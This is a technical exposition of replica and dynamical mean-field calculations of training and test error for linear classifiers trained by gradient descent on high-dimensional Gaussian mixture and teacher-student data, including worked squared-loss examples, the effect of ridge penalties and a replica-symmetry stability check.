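# Replica and dynamical mean-field methods for predicting the training and test error of gradient-trained classifiers in high dimensions

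## The learning problem and what an exact error curve means

A binary classifier assigns each input one of two labels, and training adjusts the classifier to a set of labelled examples. Training error is the fraction of those examples that it gets wrong. Test error, which many papers call generalisation error, is the fraction it gets wrong among fresh examples from the same source. Usually nobody can compute the test error in advance, so it has to be measured after training. But if the examples come from a simple enough random model, and the number of examples n and the number of input dimensions d are both large, the two errors hardly depend on which examples were drawn, and a few equations in a few unknowns give their values. These equations came from the physics of disordered magnets. The replica method gives the errors of the fully trained classifier, and dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT)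 gives them at every step of training.

The sizes n and d matter mainly through the sample ratio $\alpha = n/d$. In the proportional limit, both go to infinity at a fixed $\alpha$, and the test error becomes an ordinary function of $\alpha$ with no unspecified constants. "Exact" means only that this curve is correct in the limit for the assumed data, but it still provides much more information than a bound. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* for linear classifiers with a well-chosen penalty on the weights. When $\alpha$ is large, the actual test error falls like $1/\alpha$, while the standard bounds of learning theory, though valid, fall only like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

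### A linear classifier and its training

A linear classifier has one weight per input dimension, collected in a vector $w$. For an input $x$, it computes the output $w \cdot x/\sqrt d$ and predicts its sign, +1 or −1. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the output at a similar size as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. Multiplying the output by the true label $y$ gives the margin, $y\, w\cdot x/\sqrt d$, which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

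Counting negative margins gives the training error, but the count is flat almost everywhere as a function of $w$, so it has no useful slope. Training therefore minimises a smoother stand-in, a loss $\ell(v)$ that depends on the margin $v$. These are the usual choices:

- squared loss, $\tfrac12(1-v)^2$
- logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-v})$
- hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-v)$

The squared loss rises again once the margin passes 1, so even an example well on the correct side adds to it. The hinge loss is zero for margins of 1 or more. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum at finite weights on data that a plane can separate perfectly.

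The full objective adds a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights short:

$$\mathcal L(w) = \sum_{\mu=1}^n \ell\!\left(y_\mu \frac{w\cdot x_\mu}{\sqrt d}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers this objective in small steps of size $\eta$. Writing $v_\mu(t)$ for the margin of example $\mu$ at time $t$, one step is

$$w(t+\eta) = w(t) - \eta\left[\lambda w(t) + \sum_{\mu=1}^n \ell'(v_\mu(t))\,\frac{y_\mu x_\mu}{\sqrt d}\right].$$

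Each example moves the weights along its input vector by an amount that depends on the slope of the loss at that example's current margin.

There is a second kind of step, and both calculations for trained classifiers lean on it or on something close to it. The proximal operator of a loss sends a number $z$ to

$$\mathcal P_\tau(z) = \arg\min_x \left\{ \ell(x) + \frac{(x-z)^2}{2\tau} \right\}.$$

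The proximal operator maps a starting margin $z$ to the margin $x$ that minimizes $\ell(x) + (x-z)^2/(2\tau)$, so a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to lowering the loss and less to staying near $z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = z - \tau \ell'(x)$, which is a gradient step with the slope taken at the destination $x$ rather than at the start $z$. For the squared loss $(1-x)^2/2$, this gives $x = (z+\tau)/(1+\tau)$, which pulls the margin towards 1. For the hinge loss, a margin above 1 stays put, a margin below $1-\tau$ moves up by $\tau$, and anything in between moves to exactly 1. The logistic loss has no such closed form, but the one-variable equation is quick to solve numerically.

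### Two models of the data

In the teacher-student model, the inputs $x$ have independent standard normal entries, and a hidden vector $w^*$, the teacher, determines the labels through $y = \mathrm{sign}(w^*\cdot x/\sqrt d)$. The classifier being trained is the student. Aubin and colleagues use this version with Gaussian teacher weights, which we take to have variance one in what follows. The labels carry no noise, so a student that recovers the teacher's direction makes no mistakes.

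The Gaussian mixture works the other way round: it starts from the label and builds the input. A label $c = \pm1$ comes up with equal probability, and then

$$x = c\,\frac{v}{\sqrt d} + \sqrt{\Delta}\, z ,$$

where $z$ has independent standard normal entries and $v$ is a hidden vector of squared length $d$. The result is two round clouds of points, centred at $v/\sqrt d$ and $-v/\sqrt d$, each with noise variance $\Delta$ in every direction. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, analysed the fully trained classifier on such data. Later the same year Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, followed the training itself, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.5$ as the main two-cluster case. Those two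 values make a convenient running example.

The two cluster centres are 2 units apart, but in 1,000 dimensions with $\Delta = 0.5$, noise puts a typical point about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ units from the centre of its own cluster. Classification works only because nearly all of that noise is in directions that don't affect the label. Along $v$, the noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, while the boundary is 1 unit from each centre.

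The assumption of Gaussian inputs is strong, and it remains a concern for the whole approach. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes the regime of many samples and many dimensions as a key framework for analysing standard methods, and lists going beyond Gaussian inputs as one of the directions for future work.

### From the weights to the test error

Take the two clusters and any weight vector $w$ computed from the training set, by whatever method. Two averages over its entries turn out to matter:

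$$m = \frac{w\cdot v}{d}, \qquad C = \frac{\|w\|^2}{d}.$$

The first measures the overlap with the true direction and the second is the squared length per dimension. Now draw a fresh example with label $c$ and noise $z$. Its margin is

$$c\,\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d} = \frac{w \cdot v}{d} + \sqrt\Delta\; \frac{c\, w\cdot z}{\sqrt d} .$$

The first term is $m$. In the second, $z$ is independent of $w$, because $w$ depends only on the training set, and a fixed combination of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\Delta}\,\|w\|/\sqrt d = \sqrt{\Delta C}$. (Flipping the sign by $c$ makes no difference to a symmetric distribution.) So the margin of a fresh example is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\Delta C$, and the classifier errs when this falls below zero:

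$$\text{test error} = Q\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\Delta C}}\right) = \frac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\Delta C}}\right),$$

where $Q(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$, and erfc is the complementary error function, the same tail in another normalisation.

For this data model the formula holds for every $w$ at every $d$, without taking a limit. However many weights there are, they affect the test error only through $m$ and $C$, which physicists call order parameters. Doubling $w$ doubles both $m$ and $\sqrt C$, so the error depends only on their ratio $R = m/\sqrt C$, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the true direction, and equals $Q(R/\sqrt\Delta)$. The error is lowest at $R = 1$. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, call this lowest error the oracle risk, since reaching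 it takes knowledge of the centres. At $\Delta = 0.5$ it is $Q(1.414) \approx 0.079$, and more training data cannot bring the error below this because the clouds overlap.

The teacher-student model has a formula of its own, with $w^*$ in place of $v$ in the definition of $m$. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a geometric argument for it. Only the projection of $x$ onto the plane through $w$ and $w^*$ affects either label, and for a Gaussian input that projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane. Student and teacher disagree when it falls between their two boundary lines. With an angle $\theta$ between the vectors, these lines enclose two opposite wedges, each of angle $\theta$, out of a full turn of $2\pi$. Hence

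$$\text{test error} = \frac{\theta}{\pi} = \frac1\pi \arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{C}}\right).$$

A student at right angles to the teacher is wrong half the time, and a perfectly aligned one never.

### Averaging as a worked case

What remains is to find $m$ and $C$, and for one classifier this takes a few lines. Multiply each training input by its label and average:

$$w = \frac{\sqrt d}{n}\sum_{\mu=1}^n y_\mu x_\mu = v + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}}\; g ,$$

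where $g$ has independent standard normal entries. The signal adds up, the noise partly cancels, and each weight ends up as the true entry of $v$ plus some leftover noise of variance $\Delta/\alpha$. In the running example that variance is 0.25.

The overlap is then $m = 1 + \sqrt{\Delta/\alpha}\,(v\cdot g)/d$. Its second term is an average of $d$ independent contributions with mean zero, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. At $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$, its standard deviation is 0.05 in 100 dimensions and 0.016 in 1,000. By the same law of large numbers, $C$ converges to $1 + \Delta/\alpha = 1.25$. The errors stop depending on the sample because the order parameters are averages over all the weights, and these averages fluctuate less as $d$ grows, even though the noise in each weight does not shrink. With $d = 1000$ and $n = 2000$, drawing a new training set changes the test error of this classifier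 by only about 0.001.

To stay in the interesting range, $n$ and $d$ have to grow together at a fixed ratio. If only $n$ grows, $\Delta/\alpha$ goes to zero and the classifier finds $v$, while if only $d$ grows, the remaining noise overwhelms the signal. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) reached the same scaling in general form in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*. For the test error of a large network to fall by a finite amount, the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights.

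Putting $m = 1$ and $C = 1+\Delta/\alpha$ into the error formula gives

$$\text{test error} = Q\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta(1+\Delta/\alpha)}}\right),$$

which is $Q(1.265) \approx 0.103$ in the running example. The weights point about 27 degrees away from $v$, and the price of not knowing the direction is the gap between 0.079 and 0.103.

Lelarge and Miolane proved that no method does better from the same data in the limit, so 0.103 is also the Bayes-optimal error. The average contains all the information the examples carry about $v$ because the noise and the assumed prior on $v$ are both Gaussian. The averaging rule's optimality depends on this model being very symmetric, so it doesn't imply that training is unnecessary in general. Mignacco and colleagues found that when the clusters differ in size, the rule is optimal only with a well-tuned constant added to its output.

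Weights found by minimising a loss cannot be written as such an explicit sum, and each weight depends on every example in a complicated way. $m$ and $C$ still converge to fixed values, though these are hard to compute. Mignacco and colleagues proved the convergence for convex losses on the two clusters, and Aubin and colleagues proved it for the teacher-student model with a ridge penalty.

### Why training error needs more than the overlaps

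The derivation of the test error relies on $w$ being independent of the example's noise. This independence fails for training examples because each one influenced $w$, and that influence affects its margin.

For the averaging classifier, the sum that defines $w$ contains the term $y_\mu x_\mu$, which adds $\|x_\mu\|^2/n$ to the margin of example $\mu$. Since $\|x_\mu\|^2$ is close to $\Delta d$, the addition is close to $\Delta/\alpha$. The margin of a training example is therefore normal with the same variance as that of a fresh example, but its mean is $1 + \Delta/\alpha$ instead of 1. In the running example, the mean increases by 0.25 and the training error is $Q(1.58) \approx 0.057$, little more than half the test error. The table shows how both errors change with $\alpha$ when $\Delta = 0.5$.

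| Sample ratio $\alpha$ | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.084 |
| infinite | 0.079 | 0.079 |

A different vector with $m = 1$ and $C = 1.25$, chosen without looking at these examples, would have an error of 0.103 on both sets. So the training error must depend on more than $m$ and $C$.

For a classifier that minimises a loss, the shift differs between examples, and the proximal operator determines it. If we train without example $\mu$, its margin $h$ is a test margin, normal with mean $m$ and variance $\Delta C$. Putting the example back can move its margin from $h$ to some other value $x$, but this raises the rest of the loss by about $(x-h)^2/(2\gamma)$ for some number $\gamma$. The sum of this increase and the example's own loss $\ell(x)$ is smallest, by definition, at $x = \mathcal P_\gamma(h)$.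 Mignacco and colleagues obtain the limiting training loss by averaging $\ell(\mathcal P_\gamma(h))$ over $h$, and $\gamma$ is a third unknown in their equations, alongside $m$ and $C$.

The training error follows in one more line. Since $h = x + \gamma\ell'(x)$ at the minimum, and the right-hand side increases with $x$, the trained margin is negative exactly when $h$ lies below $\gamma\ell'(0)$. For the losses above $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so

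$$\text{training error} = Q\!\left(\frac{m + \gamma\,|\ell'(0)|}{\sqrt{\Delta C}}\right).$$

This expression differs from the test error only by the extra term in the numerator. When $\gamma$ is large, margins move easily and the classifier can fit almost anything. Averaging is the special case of a linearly decreasing loss, with $\gamma = \Delta/\alpha$.

One extra number is enough at the end of training but not partway through, because the influence of an example on its own margin builds up over all the steps so far. Mignacco and colleagues compute the training accuracy at time $t$ from a random process that describes the margin of one typical training example from the start up to $t$. One-pass training, in which each example is used for a single step and then discarded, avoids this complication but also removes the gap between training and test error that makes the problem interesting.

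### Where training ends, and how it gets there

With a convex loss and a positive ridge penalty, the objective has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it from any starting point. The training and test errors at this minimum depend on the loss, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$, and the replica method computes them without tracking the steps of gradient descent.

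Stopping training early can give a lower test error than running it to the end. If training starts from $w = 0$ in the running example, all margins are zero, so $\ell'(v_\mu)$ is the same for every example, and the first gradient step is a multiple of $\sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu$, which is the averaging classifier. Mignacco and colleagues observed that, with the logistic loss and no ridge penalty, the test error drops to the Bayes-optimal value at this first step and only rises afterwards. The direction of the weights eventually approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest possible smallest training margin for a given weight length. A calculation of the endpoint alone would miss the early minimum in test error. If the loss is not convex, even the endpoint can depend on the path taken during training. Both are reasons to use DMFT, which follows $m$, $C$ and the training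 margins through time.

The endpoint calculation goes back to the physicist Elizabeth Gardner, who in 1987 and 1988 worked out what fraction of weight vectors stores a given number of random patterns correctly. For a vector of $N$ weights with fixed length, the fraction vanishes at $2N$ patterns. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived the same result without replicas. Seung and colleagues then used replicas to compute curves of test error against the number of examples, for networks trained with a controlled amount of noise. DMFT is older and comes from the study of spin glasses, which are magnets with random couplings between atoms. A letter, *Dynamic Theory of the Spin-Glass Phase* (1981), and a longer paper by Sompolinsky and Zippelius (1982), *Relaxational dynamics of the Edwards-Anderson model*, replaced the joint motion of all the spins with the motion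 of a single spin, driven by random noise and by a delayed response to its own past. The statistics of the noise and the response must be consistent with the motion they produce.

The term "mean field" can be confusing because in much of machine learning it refers to networks with a very wide hidden layer, where one follows the distribution of the neurons. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews that work, along with versions of DMFT for wide networks that learn features. The classifier above has no hidden layer. Instead, the numbers of inputs and examples become large, and the "field" is the combined effect of all the other weights and examples on a typical one.

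## The replica calculation for a fully trained classifier

The replica method finds the order parameters $m$ and $C$ without solving for the weights, by computing the minimum value of the objective for a typical training set. The calculation below covers balanced clusters, a convex loss $\ell$ and a ridge penalty $\lambda$. *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2020) gives the full calculation for the logistic loss on this mixture, with clusters of unequal size. With a ridge penalty, a slightly shorter derivation gives the same equations.

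### A probability distribution over weights

The first step turns the minimisation into an integral. Give every weight vector the probability

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{-\beta \mathcal L(w)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-\beta\mathcal L(w)}\,dw .$$

This is the Gibbs distribution, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. As $\beta \to \infty$, which physicists call the zero-temperature limit, the distribution narrows around the minimiser of $\mathcal L$, and $-\log Z/(\beta d)$ tends to the minimum of $\mathcal L/d$.

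$Z$ depends on the training set, so the calculation averages $\log Z$ over training sets. Averaging $Z$ itself would be much easier, but rare training sets can dominate that average. Suppose nearly every training set gives $Z = e^{d}$, while a fraction $e^{-d}$ of them gives $e^{3d}$. The average of $Z$ is then about $e^{2d}$, which is $e^{d}$ times its value for a typical training set.

The replica method gets at the logarithm through powers of $Z$. Since $Z^k = e^{k\log Z} \approx 1 + k\log Z$ for small $k$,

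$$\mathbb E \log Z = \lim_{k\to0} \frac{\mathbb E Z^k - 1}{k}.$$

For a positive integer $k$, the power $Z^k$ is an integral over $k$ weight vectors $w^1,\dots,w^k$, called replicas, which share the same training set. The replicas are independent when the data are fixed, but averaging over the data couples them because they all fit the same noise.

### The average over the data

The $n$ examples are independent, so the average of $Z^k$ contains the same factor $n$ times:

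$$\mathbb E Z^k = \int dw^1\cdots dw^k\; e^{-\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\sum_a \|w^a\|^2}\left[\mathbb E\, e^{-\beta\sum_a \ell(u_a)}\right]^n .$$

Here $u_a$ is the margin of one random example under copy $a$. With the weights held fixed, the margins $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are jointly Gaussian. Their means and covariances are

$$\mathbb E\,u_a = m_a = \frac{w^a\cdot v}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u_a,u_b) = \Delta\, Q_{ab}, \qquad Q_{ab} = \frac{w^a\cdot w^b}{d}.$$

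So the bracket depends on the $kd$ weights only through the $k$ overlaps with the true direction and the $k\times k$ overlap matrix $Q$. The penalty depends only on the diagonal of $Q$.

What is left is to count how many sets of weight vectors share given overlaps. Remove from each $w^a$ its component along $v$. The remaining vectors have overlap matrix $Q - mm^{\top}$, whose determinant is the squared volume of the box they span, up to scale. In $d$ dimensions the number of such sets grows like $\det(Q-mm^\top)^{d/2}$. Up to constants that don't matter,

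$$\mathbb E Z^k \approx \int dm\,dQ\; \exp\left\{ d\left[\tfrac12\log\det(Q-mm^\top) - \tfrac{\beta\lambda}{2}\sum_a Q_{aa} + \alpha\log\mathbb E\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell(u_a)}\right]\right\}.$$

The number of integration variables no longer grows with $d$, but the exponent does. For large $d$, the saddle point, where the bracket is stationary, therefore dominates the integral. Saglietti and Zdeborová reach the same stage by introducing a conjugate variable for each overlap, which takes more work here but also works for other penalties.

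### Copies that are all alike

A general $k\times k$ matrix offers no way to set $k$ to zero. Replica symmetry does. It assumes that at the saddle point all copies have the same overlap $m$ with the true direction, and all pairs of copies have the same overlap with each other:

$$m_a = m, \qquad Q_{ab} = C \ \ (a\neq b), \qquad Q_{aa} = C + \frac{V}{\beta}.$$

The squared distance between two copies is then $2V/\beta$ per dimension, which shrinks to zero as the Gibbs distribution narrows. $V$ is the susceptibility. For a smooth loss, it equals the average inverse curvature of the objective at its minimum, so when $V$ is large, a small push on a weight moves it a long way.

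Under this assumption the margins of one example split into a shared part and private parts,

$$u_a = h + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta V}{\beta}}\;\zeta_a, \qquad h = m + \sqrt{\Delta C}\;\xi ,$$

with $\xi$ and all the $\zeta_a$ independent standard normal variables. Given $h$, the copies are independent, so the average over the private parts is some function $I(h)$ raised to the power $k$. Now $k$ is just a number in a formula. For small $k$,

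$$\log \mathbb E_h\, I(h)^k \approx k\,\mathbb E_h\log I(h), \qquad \log\det(Q-mm^\top)\approx k\left[\log\frac V\beta + \frac{\beta(C-m^2)}{V}\right].$$

Everything is proportional to $k$, which cancels. Finally let $\beta$ go to infinity. $I(h)$ is an integral over the margin $x$ of $e^{-\beta[\ell(x)+(x-h)^2/(2\gamma)]}$, with $\gamma=\Delta V$, and its smallest exponent dominates. The $x$ that gives this smallest exponent is $\mathcal P_\gamma(h)$, by the definition of the proximal operator. The result is

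$$\min_w \frac{\mathcal L(w)}{d} \;\to\; \min_{m,C}\,\max_V\left\{\frac{\lambda C}{2} + \alpha\,\mathbb E_h\left[\ell(x)+\frac{(x-h)^2}{2\gamma}\right]_{x=\mathcal P_\gamma(h)} - \frac{C-m^2}{2V}\right\}.$$

### The three equations

Setting the derivatives with respect to $m$, $V$ and $C$ to zero gives

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\Delta}\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal P_\gamma(h)-h\big],$$

$$C = m^2 + \frac{\alpha}{\Delta}\,\mathbb E\big[(\mathcal P_\gamma(h)-h)^2\big],$$

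$$1 = \lambda V + \alpha\,\mathbb E\big[1-\mathcal P_\gamma'(h)\big],$$

where $h$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\Delta C$, and $\gamma = \Delta V$. Mignacco and colleagues print an equivalent system of six equations, half of them for conjugate variables that one can eliminate. On a computer one guesses $m$, $C$ and $V$, evaluates the three one-dimensional averages, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

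As in the earlier leave-one-out argument, $h$ is the margin of a fresh example and $x=\mathcal P_\gamma(h)$ is the margin of a training example. The training margins look like a sample of test margins, each moved by one proximal step. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues, 2021) proves this relation for any fixed number of clusters. Its formulas for the two errors differ only in that the test error uses the proximal operator's input and the training error uses its output.

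The first two equations involve only the displacement $x-h$. The overlap $m$ is $\alpha/\Delta$ times the mean displacement, so if a classifier's training margins match its test margins on average, then $m=0$ and it has learned nothing. For the averaging classifier, which displaces every margin by $\Delta/\alpha$, the equations correctly give $m=1$ and $C=1+\Delta/\alpha$.

In the third equation, $1-\mathcal P'_\gamma(h)$ is the fraction of a small change in $h$ that training cancels. Over the whole training set, these fractions add up to $(1-\lambda V)d$, which without a penalty equals $d$, the number of weights. For the hinge loss, the fraction is 1 for examples that end up at a margin of exactly 1 and 0 for all others. The number of examples at exactly that margin is therefore $(1-\lambda V)d$, which is never more than the number of weights.

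Inverting the relation gives an estimate of a fitted classifier's test error without held-out data, by computing $h = x+\gamma\ell'(x)$ from each training margin $x$. For least squares, this inversion gives the textbook leave-one-out formula, which divides each residual by one minus the example's leverage.

### Squared loss by hand

For the squared loss, $\mathcal P_\gamma(h) = (h+\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The displacement is $s(1-h)$ with $s=\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, so every margin moves the same fraction $s$ of the way towards 1. The equations become

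$$m = \frac{\alpha s}{\Delta}(1-m), \qquad C = m^2+\frac{\alpha s^2}{\Delta}\left[(1-m)^2+\Delta C\right], \qquad \alpha s = 1-\lambda V .$$

The first gives $m = \alpha s/(\Delta+\alpha s)$. Putting that into the second and collecting the terms in $C$,

$$C = \frac{m^2\,(1+\Delta/\alpha)}{1-r}, \qquad r = \alpha s^2 .$$

Now take $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha>1$. The third equation gives $s=1/\alpha$, hence $r=1/\alpha$, and the general formula $Q(m/\sqrt{\Delta C})$ becomes

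$$\text{test error} = Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-1/\alpha}{\Delta(1+\Delta/\alpha)}}\right).$$

In the running example, $\gamma=1$, $V=2$, $m=0.667$ and $C=1.11$. The test error is $Q(0.894)\approx0.186$, compared with 0.103 for plain averaging. Test margins have mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.75. Training on an example moves its margin halfway to 1, so training margins have mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.37, and the training error is $Q(2.24)\approx0.013$.

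Squared loss also allows a check without replicas. The least-squares weights point along $\hat S^{-1}\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of $y_\mu x_\mu$ and $\hat S$ is the sample covariance of the noise. The averaging classifier uses $\bar u$ alone, and its cosine with the true direction is $1/\sqrt{1+\Delta/\alpha}$. Multiplying by $\hat S^{-1}$ turns the vector away from $\bar u$ in a random direction. Random matrix theory gives the eigenvalues of $\hat S$, which imply that the cosine of this turn is $\sqrt{1-1/\alpha}$, or an angle of 45 degrees at $\alpha = 2$. The product of the two cosines reproduces the formula above.

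This also explains why least squares does so badly here. The true noise is equally strong in all directions, so $\hat S^{-1}$ has nothing to correct. But with two examples per dimension, the eigenvalues of $\hat S$ range from about $0.09\Delta$ to $2.9\Delta$ by chance, and the inverse magnifies the directions where the sample happened to show little noise. As $\alpha$ falls to 1, the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero, the weights diverge, and the test error rises to one half.

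Below $\alpha=1$ there are fewer examples than weights, and least squares with a vanishing penalty puts every training margin at exactly 1. The third equation then sends $V$ to infinity and $s$ to 1, so $r=\alpha$. With $\Delta=0.5$ the test error falls to 0.232 at $\alpha\approx0.37$, climbs to 0.5 at $\alpha=1$, and returns to 0.232 only at $\alpha\approx1.55$, with about four times as much data. The maximum at $\alpha=1$ is the interpolation peak, part of what the machine-learning literature calls double descent. Mignacco and colleagues point out that Opper and Kinzel described similar behaviour in 1996.

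### What the ridge penalty does

With a penalty, the third equation is a quadratic in $\gamma$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\Delta}\gamma^2 + \left(\frac\lambda\Delta+\alpha-1\right)\gamma - 1 = 0 .$$

Its positive root gives $s$ and $r$, and the test error is $Q\big(\sqrt{(1-r)/(\Delta(1+\Delta/\alpha))}\big)$ for every $\lambda$. The table evaluates these formulas at $\Delta=0.5$.

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Test error, $\alpha=0.5$ | Test error, $\alpha=1$ | Test error, $\alpha=2$ | Training error, $\alpha=2$ |
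| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| towards 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.186 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.044 |
| towards infinity | 0.159 | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.057 |

A penalty of 0.05 removes most of the peak, and at 0.5 no peak is visible in these columns. The penalty replaces $\hat S^{-1}$ by $(\alpha\hat S+\lambda)^{-1}$, which keeps the small eigenvalues of the matrix being inverted away from zero. When $\lambda$ is much larger than all the eigenvalues of $\alpha\hat S$, the inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity and the weights point along $\bar u$ again, so the last row is the averaging classifier.

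Mignacco and colleagues show that the test error also reaches the Bayes-optimal value as $\lambda\to\infty$ for any other loss with a finite second derivative at zero. A heavy penalty keeps all margins near zero, where every example has equal weight in the gradient, as in the first gradient step from $w=0$.

Regularising without limit fails if one cluster is larger and the classifier also fits an unpenalised constant. A huge $\lambda$ then shrinks the weights towards zero but leaves the constant, so the classifier assigns every point to the larger cluster. Mignacco and colleagues find that the best $\lambda$ in this case is finite and that the error there stays above the Bayes-optimal error.

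### Hinge and logistic loss on separable data

For the hinge and logistic losses with a vanishing penalty, $\alpha=1$ has no special role. The change happens at the largest $\alpha$ for which a plane can still separate the training set perfectly. The second equation gives a way to find it. Take weights at cosine $R$ to the true direction. Separation requires lifting every negative margin to at least zero, and the equation fixes the available mean squared displacement at $\Delta(C-m^2)/\alpha$. Comparing what is needed with what is available gives the threshold that Mignacco and colleagues prove, here for balanced clusters:

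$$\alpha^* = \max_{0\le R\le1}\; \frac{1-R^2}{\int_0^\infty u^2\,\varphi\big(u+R/\sqrt\Delta\big)\,du},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For very large $\Delta$ the labels carry no usable information and $\alpha^*$ is 2, which is Gardner's storage limit. At $\Delta=0.5$ it is about 6.7, so the running example is well inside the separable region.

There, both losses lead to the maximum-margin classifier as $\lambda\to0$. In this limit, the proximal step raises every margin below some level $\kappa$ to $\kappa$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Solving the first two equations with this rule at $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$ gives $R\approx0.68$ and a test error of about 0.167. This error is somewhat lower than that of unpenalised least squares and far higher than that of averaging. About 36% of the training examples have exactly the smallest margin.

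The ranking of the losses depends on $\alpha$. Mignacco and colleagues note that unpenalised squared loss performs better than unpenalised logistic loss above $\alpha^*$, and Mai and Liao have proved that no other unpenalised convex loss does better than squared loss there. The logistic loss has the form of the correct likelihood for this mixture, so this result goes against the usual intuition that maximum likelihood is the safe choice. That intuition comes from settings with far more examples than weights.

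### The steps without a justification

The proof by Mignacco and colleagues for convex losses takes another route, and the replica derivation itself leaves several steps unjustified. Huang and Zeng (2024), in *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture*, are unusually open about the assumptions in their own version of it. Applied to the calculation above, the gaps are these:

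- The minimum of $\mathcal L$ at a given $d$ needs $\beta\to\infty$ first and $d\to\infty$ second. The calculation takes them in the opposite order.
- The identity for $\log Z$ needs $k\to0$ at fixed $d$. The saddle point needs $d\to\infty$ at fixed $k$. Again the calculation swaps the limits.
- The formula for $\mathbb EZ^k$ holds for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, and the calculation then uses it near $k=0$. Different functions can agree at all positive integers and disagree in between.
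- Nothing in the integral forces the dominant saddle point to treat all copies alike. Symmetry of the integrand doesn't guarantee symmetry of the point that dominates it.

The third step looks suspicious at first because the number of pairs of copies, $k(k-1)/2$, turns negative once $k$ drops below 1. This sign change is why the calculation takes a maximum over $V$, even though the problem started as a minimisation.

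The last assumption at least comes with a test. Shift every $h$ by a small independent random amount of variance $\varepsilon$. The slope of the loss at each training example changes by $(1-\mathcal P'_\gamma(h))/\gamma$ times the shift. Those changes push on the weights, which respond with susceptibility $V$, and the new weights shift the margins once more. Following the variances round the loop, the new shift has variance $\alpha\,\mathbb E[(1-\mathcal P'_\gamma)^2]\,\varepsilon$. Disturbances die out if

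$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(1-\mathcal P_\gamma'(h))^2\big] < 1 .$$

This is the zero-temperature form of the de Almeida–Thouless condition. When it fails, the replica-symmetric saddle point is unstable and its predictions can't be trusted.

For a convex loss with $\lambda>0$, the condition always holds. The share $1-\mathcal P'_\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the share itself, and the third equation gives $\alpha\,\mathbb E[1-\mathcal P'_\gamma] = 1-\lambda V < 1$. For squared loss, the left-hand side of the condition equals the $r$ in the test error. The factor $1/(1-r)$ in $C$ sums all the trips round the loop, and the peak at $\alpha=1$ occurs where this sum diverges.

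A non-convex loss can violate the condition. If $\ell(x)+(x-h)^2/(2\gamma)$ has two equally low minima for some $h$, the proximal operator jumps there and the average of its squared slope is infinite. Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee that the saddle point is the right one, because the condition covers only small disturbances and a better saddle point may lie far away. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, associate broken replica symmetry with a landscape of many well-separated near-optimal solutions.

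Researchers still use the replica method even though proofs are available for convex losses, partly because it adapts quickly to new problems. Saglietti and Zdeborová used it to calculate the test error of a classifier trained on the outputs of another trained classifier (knowledge distillation). They made copies of both classifiers, coupled them through the shared data, and derived a closed set of equations whose predictions agreed with their numerical experiments. They left a rigorous derivation to later work.

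### An L1 penalty and correlated noise

Replacing the ridge term by an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, leaves the treatment of the examples untouched. A training margin is still the proximal operator applied to a fresh margin. The change is on the side of the weights. In both cases, and still with round clusters, each weight in the limit behaves like the solution of a problem of its own,

$$w_j = \arg\min_w\left\{\frac\tau2 w^2 - b_j w + \text{penalty}(w)\right\}, \qquad b_j = A v_j + B z_j ,$$

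where $z_j$ is standard normal and the loss determines the constants:

$$\tau = \frac{\alpha\Delta}{\gamma}\mathbb E[1-\mathcal P_\gamma'(h)], \qquad A=\frac\alpha\gamma\mathbb E[\mathcal P_\gamma(h)-h], \qquad B^2=\frac{\alpha\Delta}{\gamma^2}\mathbb E[(\mathcal P_\gamma(h)-h)^2].$$

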